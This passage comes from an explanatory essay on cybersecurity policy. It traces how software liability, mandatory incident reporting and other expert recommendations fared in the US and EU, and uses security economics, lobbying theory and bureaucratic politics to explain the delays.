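| Makers report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | September 11, 2026 | Yes |
| Makers compensate individuals for harm from defective software, whether or not they were careless (Product Liability Directive) | For products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | No |
| Makers design products securely, ship them with secure settings and provide security updates (Cyber Resilience Act) | December 11, 2027 | No |

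Under the reporting duty, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The Act's provisions on fines, which can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, take effect in December 2027, along with the main duties.

Suppose attackers use a flaw that the maker of a home storage drive should have fixed to wipe a family's photographs. If the maker put the drive on the market in 2025, the family has to rely on a 1985 directive that was not written with software in mind. If the drive goes on the market in January 2027, the family can claim the cost of recovering the files without proving that the maker was careless. The maker cannot use a contract clause to exclude this liability, and the attackers' part in the damage does not reduce what it owes. Each member state has to write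 these rules into its own law, so a family in a country that is late may have to wait.

A dentist who loses patient records on an identical drive gets no compensation under the directive, because it does not cover data used for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial losses, so an airline in Delta's position would still depend on its contract. The American panels wanted to protect organizations that suffer breaches as well as individuals, so even the European law falls well short of their aim.

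Europe had some advantages in getting this far. Its governments had accepted liability without fault for ordinary products since 1985, and only had to extend it to software. Many of the largest software companies are American, so part of the cost may fall on firms with less influence in European parliaments. This second advantage is a guess, and European industry also lobbied hard over both laws.

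### From voluntary sharing to compulsory reporting

The National Research Council raised liability and the other option, "mandated reporting of security breaches" that could threaten critical functions of society, in the same sentence in 2002, and referred to the 1991 report for both. The two recommendations have had very different histories, even though the same experts made them together and in the same tentative language.

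Five years earlier, the presidential commission had preferred voluntary sharing, with industry clearing houses that would remove a victim's name before warning other companies. Clinton's 1998 directive encouraged this, and banks opened the first one in 1999. Companies worried that journalists would obtain their reports under freedom of information law, so Congress exempted the reports in 2002.

Companies still had good reasons to keep quiet. The National Research Council explained that a computer attack leaves no wreckage for the public to see, so the victim can easily hide it. Publicity may frighten customers and embarrass managers. Yet investigators need reports to tell whether the same people carried out attacks in different places, and engineers need them to redesign systems. The council suggested aviation as a model, because airlines report near misses as well as accidents. It judged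 that victims in computing had put saving face first and that there was "no effective reporting".

States acted before Congress did. From 2003 California required companies to tell residents when intruders took their personal data, and by 2018 every state had a similar law. But these laws did not require a company to report an intruder in a power plant's control system if no personal data was involved. In 2015 Congress tried again to encourage voluntary sharing, this time with a temporary law that protected companies from lawsuits over the information they shared. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reported that in November 2026 associations of infrastructure companies were asking Congress to renew the law for another ten years.

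The Solarium Commission recommended compulsory reporting in 2020. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), Congress eventually acted because of concern after the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the Colonial Pipeline attack, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine adding urgency. One Senate bill gave companies 24 hours to report an incident, but business groups wanted at least 72. The Justice Department and the FBI objected shortly before the final vote because companies would report to CISA but not directly to the FBI. Supporters failed to get the measure into the defense bill in December 2021, but Congress passed it in March 2022 as part of a large spending bill.

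Business groups got much of what they wanted. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The government cannot release the reports under freedom of information law or use them as evidence in enforcement actions. Poireault (2026) noted in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* that this protection covers the report but not the underlying incident. A company that fails to report can face a subpoena and then a court case, and if it is a federal contractor, it could lose its eligibility for government work.

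None of this binds companies until CISA issues a final rule, which must define who has to report and what counts as serious. The agency published a draft in April 2024. One security executive estimated for Poireault that it would cover about 316,000 organizations, including 72,000 defense contractors that already report to the Pentagon. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, then targets of May and September 2026. A shutdown at its parent department, Homeland Security, caused part of the delay.

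The draft also met opposition, since many commenters wanted a narrower rule, less paperwork and a better fit with other federal requirements. Their complaint about overlap had merit, as a federal council in 2023 counted 45 reporting requirements already in force across 22 agencies. In September 2026 companies were still telling the GAO about redundant and conflicting rules (Geller, *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, 2026). Cairncross, still national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing ones (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). He could urge the agencies to agree, but he lacked the mandate over regulation that FDD had asked for.

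The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, although other regulators have their own rules for pipelines, banks and publicly traded companies. Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so companies are unlikely to have to report under the 2022 law before 2027.

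Mascellino also described a new form that CISA had released the day before. It asks for more detail about how the attackers got in, which the agency hopes will help it connect incidents that look unrelated. The National Research Council described nearly the same purpose in 2002. Filling in the form is still voluntary for most of the organizations that could use it.

Once the rule is final, the next problem will be reading the reports. In September 2026, while CISA was finishing the rule, it was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Without enough staff to analyze reports from hundreds of thousands of organizations, the agency would have a mandate to collect them but could do little with them.

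### How long each one took

Each number of years in the table below is the later calendar year minus the earlier one. The table gives both possibilities where the National Research Council's reference to its 1991 report leaves the starting date uncertain.

| Recommendation | First proposed | Adopted | Years to adoption | Implemented | Years to implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accountable official in the Pentagon | 1996 | 1996, by directive | 0 | In part, with limited money and authority | Not complete after 30 |
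| One official in the White House | 1997 | 1998, by directive; 2021, by law | 1 by directive, 24 by law | In part since 2021 | Not complete after 29 |
| Software liability, United States | 1991 or 2002 | No | None after 24 to 35 | No | None after 24 to 35 |
| Software liability, European Union | 2022 | 2024 | 2 | Due to begin December 2026 | 4, if on time |
| Voluntary sharing of attack information | 1997 | 1998, by directive | 1 | In part from 1999 | 2, for the first center |
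| Compulsory reporting, United States | 1991 or 2002 | 2022 | 20 to 31 | Not yet for most companies | None after 24 to 35 |

The European row understates how long the European Union took, because it counts only from the European Commission's formal proposal of the legislation. European experts had discussed software liability long before 2022. If the American count for compulsory reporting started with the bills of 2021, adoption would have taken one year instead of two or three decades.

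Three cases can illustrate a pattern but can't prove it, and these three are well known partly because they dragged on for so long. A recommendation that an agency quietly carried out in six months would not be among them. The main difference between the steps seems to be whose agreement each one needed. A president could create a coordinator or encourage voluntary sharing with a signature, and did so within a year. Because the coordinator's post needed so little agreement, it was also easy to abolish.

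The steps that needed Congress took decades. The Solarium Commission had turned the two that succeeded into specific proposals, and its members in Congress could attach them to bills that were almost certain to pass. Neither exposed anyone to unlimited costs. Creating a cyber director left the departments in control of their budgets, and the reporting law offered companies legal protection in exchange for information. But a liability law would have to take money from vendors to compensate their customers, and a safe harbor is worth little to companies whose license terms already protect them.

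Liability may also be a worse idea, or a harder one to write into law. Lawmakers can specify who must report an attack and by when, but there is no agreed test for how secure a program should be. Congress may have been right to hesitate. Court rulings in Europe should help settle this, although the first are several years away.

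## The view that those who could act do not bear the cost

A software liability law would make vendors pay for harm that now falls mostly on their customers. Economists who study security think misplaced costs like this explain far more than what happened to this one proposal. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who had studied fraud at cash machines, made the best-known version of their argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He wrote that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do.

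### Who pays when a system fails

His first example was cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually faced widespread fraud, while American banks had much less.

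The American banks spent less on security than the European ones, but they spent the money more effectively. The comparison suggests that a bank that bears the losses will look harder for their causes, but not that it will spend more. Four countries are a small sample, and their banks surely differed in other ways.

Computer owners have even less reason to act when the victim is a stranger. The economist Hal Varian, whom Anderson cites, thought that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computers but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using them to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Varian wanted network operators to bear the cost of attacks that start on their networks, because they could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves.

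Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*, applied the same reasoning to power companies. A utility saves money by sending commands to its equipment over the Internet. If attackers then black out a city for a week, the utility loses a week's sales there, but its customers lose much more. Moore and Anderson therefore expected utilities to spend too little on protection. They deduced this from the incentives and did not measure what utilities spent.

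To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose a safeguard costs a firm $1 million and cuts the chance of a breach by two percentage points. A breach would cost the firm $10 million and society, including the firm, $100 million.

| | For the firm | For society, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a breach | $10 million | $100 million |
| Expected saving from the safeguard (2 percent of that cost) | $0.2 million | $2 million |
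| Price of the safeguard | $1 million | $1 million |
| Result of buying it | Loses $0.8 million | Gains $1 million |

A manager who understands all this and answers only to shareholders will not install the safeguard. Another expert report would not change that decision, because the manager already agrees that the safeguard works. A security officer at a large financial institution made a similar point to the National Research Council's 2007 committee, saying that executives had few incentives to adopt good practices. The government could change the manager's decision by making the firm bear more than $50 million of the damage, paying it a little over $0.8 million to install the safeguard, or ordering it to do so.

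Real managers don't have numbers like these. Moore and Anderson complained that security companies exaggerate the threat and victims hide their losses. In 2009 AT&T's chief security officer told Congress that cyber criminals made more than $1 trillion a year in profit. That would have been about 7 percent of the American economy and more than the whole information technology industry. Banks in most countries would not publish even their total losses from online fraud.

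This uncertainty may be a separate cause of inaction. Moore and Anderson describe a model by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore in which one firm bears all its own losses but does not know which of its weak points attackers will find cheapest to exploit. If the firm is unsure enough, it may protect nothing. If it can invest again later, it may do best to wait for an attack and then fix whatever failed. Moore and Anderson conclude that uncertainty could explain low spending just as well as externalities do. If they are right, making firms pay for the harm they cause others would solve only part of the problem.

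### Buyers who cannot judge and sellers in a hurry

Customers often don't reward careful vendors by paying more for secure products. Anderson explained why with the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000, the average value. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars come to market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

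Similarly, any vendor of security products can claim that its software is secure, but few customers can check. Customers won't pay extra for security they can't verify, so vendors spend their money on marketing instead of engineering.

How well independent testing remedies this depends on who pays the tester. Under the Orange Book, an American standard for secure computers, the government evaluated the products it would itself rely on. A later European scheme had the vendor pay a commercial laboratory, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement. Vendors could then shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the Common Criteria and found none of them satisfactory. His cases may have been worse than average, because people don't usually call in an expert when an evaluation has gone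 well.

Vendors also have good reasons to hurry. Software becomes more useful as more people use it and as outside developers write more programs for it, and customers find it expensive to switch. The first company to win many users can therefore dominate a market for years. Strict security would slow the product down and make work harder for the developers the company needs to attract. Anderson called it "perfectly rational" in many such markets to ship on Tuesday and get the product right by version 3.

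On this account, we would expect a vendor to add security once it dominates its market. Microsoft switched on the Windows firewall in 2004, when it had dominated the market for years, which fits that sequence. So the theory predicts that vendors will tend to follow good advice late rather than ignore it forever.

This view also predicts which advice people will follow early. Companies readily adopted SSH, a tool for logging in to distant computers securely, because it protected even the first company to install it. Engineers have also designed more secure versions of the systems that look up Internet addresses and route traffic, but these do little good until many networks use them, and in 2011 few did. A panel that recommends changes like these has to persuade many networks at once.

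### Why a rule's opponents organize first

The political half of the economic explanation is about why Congress often doesn't require firms to protect others when the market gives them too little reason to. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that, contrary to a common assumption, people with a shared interest won't necessarily work together to advance it. In a large group, each member gets the benefit whether or not they help, and one person's help makes almost no difference. Rational, self-interested members will therefore leave the work to others unless someone compels them to contribute or offers them something extra. A small group can manage better because each member has more at stake.

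If a law made 100 firms like the one in the example buy the safeguard, each would lose $0.8 million. Everyone else would gain a total of $180 million, because each safeguard saves outsiders $1.8 million (2 percent of $90 million). Divided among 300 million people, that is 60 cents each. A firm could spend $500,000 to defeat the law and still save money if it succeeded, while no citizen would sensibly spend more than 60 cents to support it. The law could fail even though the public would gain more than twice what the firms would lose.

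Economists usually describe this as a matter of concentrated and dispersed interests. Giberson's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* notes that Olson did not use quite those words, and that the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had described the pattern in a 1935 book on tariffs. Olson's main contribution was to explain how groups organize at all. Most industries have few enough firms to organize voluntarily. He cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members.

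The evidence since then is mixed. *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005) called the poor empirical support for Olson's argument about business lobbying "puzzling", since the argument should work best for business. *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups* looked at industry associations instead of individual firms and found that industries dominated by a few companies were more likely to have politically active associations. That is closer to what Olson claimed, but an active association does not always get the policies it wants.

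### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

Senators Joseph Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican, led the most serious attempt of that period to set security standards for critical infrastructure. Their bill covered systems whose failure could cause mass casualties, catastrophic economic loss or serious harm to national security. The first version would have required the owners of these systems to meet standards that companies and officials drafted together. The sponsors could not find enough votes, so they made the standards voluntary and offered companies that adopted them partial protection from lawsuits after an attack. Lieberman described the change in a floor debate published in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012).

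On July 26, 2012, the Senate voted 84 to 11 to take up the revised bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of the Feedback on Cybersecurity from “Fortune 500” Companies* (2013). Five days later the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wrote to every senator opposing the bill and warning that it might count their votes in its annual scorecard. On August 2 a motion to end debate, which needed 60 votes, failed 52 to 46, as the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012) shows. The majority leader, Harry Reid, supported the bill but voted no so that he could call for another vote. The motion failed again on November 14, 51 to 47.

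The rise from 11 opponents to 46 in a week does not measure the effect of the Chamber's letter, because senators often agree to start debating a bill that they intend to block.

Businesses' positions on the legislation fit the economic theory fairly well. Congressional Digest reported that technology companies mostly favored it, while many bricks-and-mortar businesses, especially those that stood to lose money, opposed it. The Chamber, the National Association of Manufacturers, the American Petroleum Institute and groups representing telephone companies and retailers endorsed a rival bill, the SECURE IT Act. The bill offered companies threat information and legal immunity for sharing their own, without the security standards that would have given the government a say in how they protected their systems.

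The theory explains less well why they kept fighting after the standards became voluntary, since a company that declined to join would have paid nothing. The sponsors were baffled, and in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*, they reminded the Chamber that it had coauthored a paper in March 2011 asking for incentives to adopt security practices voluntarily. Senator Dianne Feinstein said she had invited the Chamber to send better wording for the bill's legal protections and had received none.

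The Chamber did not believe the standards would stay voluntary, which was a reasonable worry because the same sponsors had wanted them to be compulsory a few months earlier. In November, Lieberman told the Senate that if the bill failed, President Obama could order standards for critical industries and have regulators enforce them where existing law allowed. The Chamber also thought the bill's protection from lawsuits was too weak and objected to a section it believed would force companies to disclose attacks publicly.

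Many large companies seem to have been less hostile to the bill than the Chamber was. After the August vote, Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote to the 500 largest American companies, and about 300 replied. His staff on the Senate Commerce Committee reported that very few opposed the bill outright and many supported a voluntary program. But the staff had an interest in that conclusion, and Rockefeller had asked about a program that companies could adopt "as they so choose". Next TV's *Sen. Commerce Staff* pointed out that the voluntary condition had always been the sticking point, so the companies' position may have been close to the Chamber's.

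Some opponents objected for reasons that had little to do with business costs. Senator Charles Grassley did not trust the Department of Homeland Security to run the program, because the department had spent nearly $500 million on security rules for chemical plants and, after five years, had only begun to approve plans for more than 4,000 sites. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison objected that Reid would not allow amendments. Senator John McCain said that votes on about five amendments might be enough to move the bill forward, and Lieberman replied that he was sure Reid would agree, but the motion failed minutes later. *KEY VOTE* (2012), by the conservative lobbying group Heritage Action, warned of a "massive regulatory regime" for the Internet. The group also counted the vote in its ratings of legislators.

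In *What Happened to the Cybersecurity Bill?* (2012), Stewart Baker, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, blamed several groups. He agreed with Democrats that the Chamber had accepted concessions and kept campaigning against the bill. But he thought privacy groups had been equally important, because they made information sharing controversial even though both parties supported it, and this ruled out a smaller compromise. He also faulted McCain for failing to deliver a deal and the White House for threatening to veto the House's information-sharing bill on what he considered flimsy grounds. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Cybersecurity Legislation Vote* (2012) blamed Senate Republicans. Party alone does not account for the November result, since four Republicans voted to proceed and five Democrats voted against.

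Olson would probably not have chosen this case to illustrate his theory. He argued that single industries have disproportionate power but business as a whole does not, and he named the Chamber as an example of a large, weakly organized federation. His argument applies better to the petroleum and telephone associations that sided with it. The privacy groups also fit his theory poorly, because they organized effectively for an interest that millions of people share. Olson conceded that his theory was not much use for studying philanthropic groups, and the privacy groups may count as philanthropic.

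The bill also had organized supporters, including the president, the head of the National Security Agency and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a majority of senators voted with them in both attempts. Business opposition probably lost the bill some of the nine votes it still needed in November, but the same lobbying would not have blocked the motion if 51 votes had been enough.

### The case for voluntary standards

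In February 2012 the Chamber sent Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, to argue against the original, compulsory version. In *Securing America's Future*, Ridge (2012) told senators that infrastructure companies already spent heavily on security because it was overwhelmingly in their interest. That may well have been true, but economists would reply that a company can protect its own interest without protecting everyone who depends on it.

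His practical objections were better. Attackers change their methods faster than regulators change their rules, and the slow progress of the incident reporting rule supports him. A technical standard that took as long to write could require defenses that attackers had already learned to beat. Ridge also warned that if every company had to use the same defenses, an attacker who got past one company's could get past the others' too.

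Rules can also draw effort away from security. The Business Roundtable complained in its *BRT CEO Letter to Senate Leaders Regarding Provisions in S. 3414*, signed by MasterCard's chief executive, that the revised bill would still move scarce resources "from security to compliance". A company might have its best engineers prepare for an audit instead of looking for intruders. Moore and Anderson have no particular sympathy for this lobby, but they also observed that companies had repeatedly gamed the certification schemes meant to prove that products were secure.

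Companies also need money to meet a legal duty, and government needs money and staff to enforce it. Ridge said that outside audits would be expensive, particularly for small businesses, and more than 96 percent of the Chamber's members had 100 or fewer employees. The bill would have covered few firms that small if officials had kept to the most critical systems, though Ridge feared they would interpret their powers broadly. The chemical plants Grassley cited were under a legal duty, but after five years the department had barely begun approving their security plans. The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group that had endorsed the rival bill, later urged the government to spend more on security and complained that it mostly ignored its own expert commissions.

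The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter supporting S. 1353, the “Cybersecurity Act of 2013”* (2013) backed a narrower bill from Rockefeller and a Republican colleague that relied on voluntary, industry-led standards. Obama had meanwhile ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a voluntary framework. The Chamber's support for the bill makes it more likely that its stated fear of government control was sincere.

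If the safeguard in the invented example were voluntary, the firm would still be $0.8 million worse off for buying it. A reward might change that, but protection from lawsuits would be a poor one because the firm already escapes most of the damage from a breach. Suppose the firm has a 5 percent chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million. Its expected loss is $0.5 million, so even a government promise to remove that loss completely would be worth less to the firm than the $1 million price of the safeguard.

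Voluntary standards should therefore work best where companies bear most of their own losses and mainly need good advice. They are weakest for power grids and water systems, which the 2012 bill covered and where most of the harm would fall on other people. The industry groups had good arguments against detailed, slow-moving rules, but weaker ones against any duty at all. According to Lieberman, even the compulsory version would have set general principles and left each company to decide how to meet them.

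### Agencies that lose their own secrets

Externalities are a less convincing explanation for the Pentagon. During the November 2012 debate, Senator Barbara Mikulski said that a foreign actor had stolen key plans for the F-35 fighter, and that intruders in another attack had taken enough sensitive Pentagon documents to fill a line of delivery trucks from Washington to Baltimore. The Defense Department would suffer directly if an enemy used such material in a war. Yet the Defense Science Board's follow-up showed that the department had underfunded much of its own cyber defense.

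A defender of the theory could apply it to individual offices and officials within the department. If the Army pays to secure a shared network, the Navy gets part of the benefit, and an official who cuts the security budget may have left before anyone discovers the damage. This explanation is probably partly right. But if an economist can always find an office that escapes the harm, no evidence could count against the theory.

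Anderson offered a more specific reason, using the example of an American intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows. The agency could tell Microsoft and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. Its staff would get credit for successful spying, while their superiors would probably never learn of foreign operations that used the same flaw against Americans. Moore and Anderson describe a game-theory model of this choice, in which two rival states search for flaws and decide whether to disclose or hoard them. If neither state cares about the harm to the public, both hoard. As they take more of that harm into account, the less skilled state switches to disclosing.

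An agency with every reason to defend itself can also fail because attackers have an easier job. Anderson imagined a product with a million flaws, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. On these assumptions, a defender who tests for ten million hours will find about 10,000, which leaves only a 1 percent chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. (Anderson gave the figures as 100,000 and 10 percent, but his own assumptions imply the lower ones, which make the defender's position even worse.)

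Neither argument explains why the Pentagon neglected cheaper measures. An agency might keep a software flaw secret because it wants to spy on other countries, but the department gave nobody a new weapon by spending so little on warning centers and test attacks.

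## The view that agencies and Congress are built to resist change

An agency can neglect its own defenses even when it would suffer the harm and its leaders know about the danger. In *Spying Blind*, Zegart (2007) explained why the CIA and the FBI adapted so poorly to terrorism after the Soviet Union collapsed, and why the government acted on so few of the recommendations she had counted. She gave three reasons: organizations are bad at changing themselves, the people in charge gain little from reforming them, and American government gives opponents many chances to block or weaken a law. Cyber security panels have asked for many of the same kinds of change, often from the same departments.

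### Habits inside an agency

Zegart starts with problems that affect any organization. Leaders lack the time and information to compare every option, so they settle for one that seems good enough. Specialized offices lose track of each other's work. Procedures outlive the conditions they were designed for, because longtime employees teach them to new hires and dislike people who do things differently.

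In January 2000 the CIA watched al Qaeda members meet in Malaysia. It learned the full name and passport number of one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and found that he had a multiple-entry US visa. The agency did not put him on the State Department's watch list until August 23, 2001, nineteen days before he helped crash an airliner into the Pentagon. Zegart argues that CIA officers weren't in the habit of listing such people. They had rarely needed to keep terrorists out of the country during the Cold War, so the agency had no training program or established procedure for adding names to the list. One employee told investigators he believed it was "not incumbent" even on the CIA's special bin Laden unit to do so.

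The FBI had 56 field offices that worked largely on their own, which suited investigating local crime. In the summer of 2001 an agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools. Agents in Minneapolis detained a suspicious flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, and the New York office began looking for al-Mihdhar and a second hijacker. The agents on each case did not know about the other two. Some agents kept their files in shoeboxes, and the bureau's computers could not search its case files for a phrase like "flight training school".

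Private companies struggle with old habits too. Of the 5.5 million American businesses the Census Bureau tracked in 1990, 31 percent no longer existed four years later. When a company fails, others can take over its customers, but a government agency with outdated habits usually survives. Zegart cites a Herbert Kaufman study that found 85 percent of a sample of agencies from 1923 still existed fifty years later.

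### Who gains from a reform

Presidents would benefit from agencies that work better, but they have little time, and voters don't reward them for improving the CIA's personnel system. Voters don't reward members of Congress for this either, and members gain influence when there are more separate agencies to oversee. Officials in rival agencies have the most direct reason to resist reform, because strengthening one agency often weakens another.

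In 1992 the chairmen of the House and Senate intelligence committees introduced bills to put all the intelligence agencies under a powerful new director. The existing director of central intelligence was supposed to coordinate 13 agencies but controlled less than 20 percent of their combined budget. The secretary of defense controlled nearly all the rest. That March the secretary, Dick Cheney, told the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee in a letter that the bills could weaken intelligence support for commanders in wartime. He threatened to recommend a veto, and the bills failed.

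Zegart thought Cheney's argument had little merit but was politically effective, because it made reformers seem willing to risk soldiers' lives for better coordination. It is hard to prove that self-interest motivated him, since a secretary who was sincerely worried about the troops could have written the same letter. The two chairmen's support for reform also counts against the claim that legislators avoid it, although a more powerful director would probably have made their committees more important.

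### Many chances to weaken a law

The largest reforms usually need a new law, which has to get through committees, win majorities in both chambers and normally get the president's signature. Opponents who can't stop a bill can still bargain for changes to it. As a result, a new agency may start work with weaknesses that its opponents deliberately wrote into the law.

Zegart's main example is the creation of the CIA in 1947. The departments of State, Justice, War and Navy worked together to limit the new agency's power over their own intelligence units. The resulting law made the CIA's director responsible for coordinating intelligence work across the government, but gave him strong control over money and staff only within the agency. It also protected the existing units' right to keep collecting and analyzing intelligence.

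The law also barred the CIA from domestic security work. Legislators feared creating a secret police, and the FBI lobbied to protect its jurisdiction. The division had a good purpose, but it left the CIA following terrorists abroad and the FBI looking for them at home.

Seventy-four years later, Congress gave the national cyber director a similar combination of wide responsibility and little control over spending. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) had not asked for much more. It proposed that the director review agencies' cyber budgets but not manage any agency's daily operations. A panel that wants Congress to pass its proposal may have to compromise in this way before publishing it.

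### How commitments get lost

A new program has to compete for money with the ones an agency already runs. Suppose salaries, leases and signed contracts take $940 million of an agency's $1 billion budget, and a panel recommends a new security program that would cost $30 million a year. That is 3 percent of the budget, but half of the $60 million that the agency's head can redirect. The programs already using that $60 million have managers, contractors and supporters in Congress who know what they would lose. The new program has no staff to defend it yet, and its main benefit would be that some attacks do not happen.

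Even a clear order from the top may not move much money or staff. The FBI formally made terrorism its first priority in 1998, but in September 2001 only 6 percent of its staff worked on it. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, declared war on bin Laden in a December 1998 memo and wanted no people or resources spared. He then tried and failed to greatly enlarge the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which had five analysts assigned to bin Laden on September 11, 2001.

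Turnover makes these commitments easier to forget. *Implementing Change* (Zegart, 2011) reported that cabinet secretaries served a median of 3.3 years, compared with an average of seven years for corporate chief executives. Eight people had held the FBI's top counterterrorism job since September 2001, for about a year each. A secretary who receives a panel's report halfway through a median term has about 20 months left. Agencies start preparing a budget roughly a year and a half before the spending year begins, so the secretary may be leaving just as the first money arrives. The next secretary did not ask for the report and may get little credit for finishing a predecessor's project.

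The CIA had five chiefs between 1991 and 1994. One of them, Robert Gates, appointed 14 internal task forces on reform, including one on how to warn policymakers of new threats. The task forces produced modest changes that faded, and the 9/11 Commission later found that the improvements in warning had not lasted.

Changes of president have had a similar effect on cyber policy. The Solarium Commission had wanted to strengthen a center that, as FDD described it, combined intelligence on cyber threats from different agencies. The Biden administration reestablished the center, but in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then President Trump's director of national intelligence, announced that it would close, under a plan that also cut her office's staff by 40 percent. The closure ended monthly classified briefings for companies that run critical infrastructure. New leaders are sometimes right to drop their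 predecessors' programs, but a recommendation that takes ten years to carry out has to survive several such decisions.

Sharing responsibility also makes it easier for agencies not to act. If several agencies share a task, each can leave the expensive part to the others, and no single official has to explain why nobody did it. Before September 2001, 46 agencies were involved in counterterrorism without a common strategy or budget. In 2020 the Solarium Commission found that departments with different cyber responsibilities "compete for resources and authority". In these conditions, no agency is responsible for a recommendation addressed to "the government" unless somebody with power over all the agencies assigns it to one.

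Dividing work among offices can also hide a danger, even when every office reports correctly. Zegart borrows an example from the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond, in which nine analysts each watch one kind of terrorist group in one region and report whether it is becoming more active.

| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups linked to al Qaeda | Yes | Yes | No |
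| Groups linked to Iran | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other groups | Yes | No | No |

The analysts work in three bureaus of three. A bureau chief alerts the agency's director if at least two of the bureau's analysts say yes, and the director alerts the president after hearing from at least two chiefs. Even if the analysts report the same facts, whether the president is warned can depend on how the bureaus are divided. If each bureau covers a region, only the chief for region A alerts the director, so the president gets no warning. If each bureau covers a kind of group, the chiefs for al Qaeda and Iran both alert the director, who warns the president.

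If you swap the rows and columns, the warning gets through only when the bureaus cover regions, so the example does not show that organizing by group is better. A panel that recommends moving offices around may therefore fix one blind spot and create another.

### Asking committees to give up their power

The Solarium Commission's proposal for new congressional committees is a good test of this view because the people who had to approve it would have lost power. The commission wanted a permanent select committee on cybersecurity in the House and a select committee in the Senate. The committees would write legislation, authorize spending, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and consider nominations. The commission modeled them on the intelligence committees, which Congress created in the 1970s after investigations blamed abuses by intelligence agencies partly on poor oversight.

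Groover and Fielden (2023), in *Cybersecurity Considerations for the New Congress*, cited an estimate that 80 committees and subcommittees claimed some responsibility for cybersecurity. A stricter measure is the number that held hearings on it. Cordero and Thaw (2020), in *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission’s Mandate to Fix Congressional Oversight*, found that at least 17 committees held at least 56 hearings on cybersecurity during the Congress of 2017 and 2018.

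Langevin (2020), a commissioner and Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, explained in *Hearing of the House Rules Committee* how this affects legislation. He described a debate that week over three bills on the security of the power grid. The chairman of the Homeland Security Committee complained that the bills would keep the agencies involved too separate, and the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee replied that the bills belonged to his committee. Langevin thought both were right. If the bills had brought in more agencies, House leaders could have sent them to more committees too, so the members of Energy and Commerce had good reason to keep them narrow.

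The commission tried to limit the resistance. Its proposal left the Armed Services and intelligence committees in charge of the activities they already oversaw, and it offered the leaders of other relevant committees seats on the new ones. The change would not have needed the president's signature or any agency's agreement, since each chamber sets up its own committees.

Congress still did not adopt the recommendation. In February 2021 the commission's other chairman, Representative Mike Gallagher, renewed the call for it after the SolarWinds espionage campaign, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. He pointed out that the House had created a homeland security committee after September 11. That August the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) acknowledged that the idea had "met resistance" and was unlikely to advance soon. His co-chairman, Senator King, said in 2022 that consolidating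 the committees was "virtually impossible" because nobody wanted to give up jurisdiction. A later progress report covered 116 recommendations, including some the commission had added after 2020. It rated only this one as facing "significant barriers", according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Has Progress Made Been in Federal Cybersecurity?*. In October 2025 FDD found that Congress still had "no appetite" for the change.

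Congress was much more willing to reorganize the executive branch. Langevin said that more than 50 of the commission's 82 original recommendations were for Congress, and that the House had put more than 20 of them into that year's defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee included 11 in its version. Divided responsibility complicated some others but did not stop them. They fell outside the committee's jurisdiction and had to wait for the debate in the full Senate, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-458*.

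Cordero and Thaw had expected resistance to permanent committees, so two months before the commission reported, they proposed a temporary joint committee of both chambers. After the report came out, they suggested that their committee could be a first step toward the permanent ones. Groover and Fielden later proposed a joint committee that could only give advice. It would take little authority from existing committees, but it would also be one more body recommending action that others had to approve. In 2023, with support from both parties, the House created a select committee on competition with China, but did not give it the power to advance legislation.

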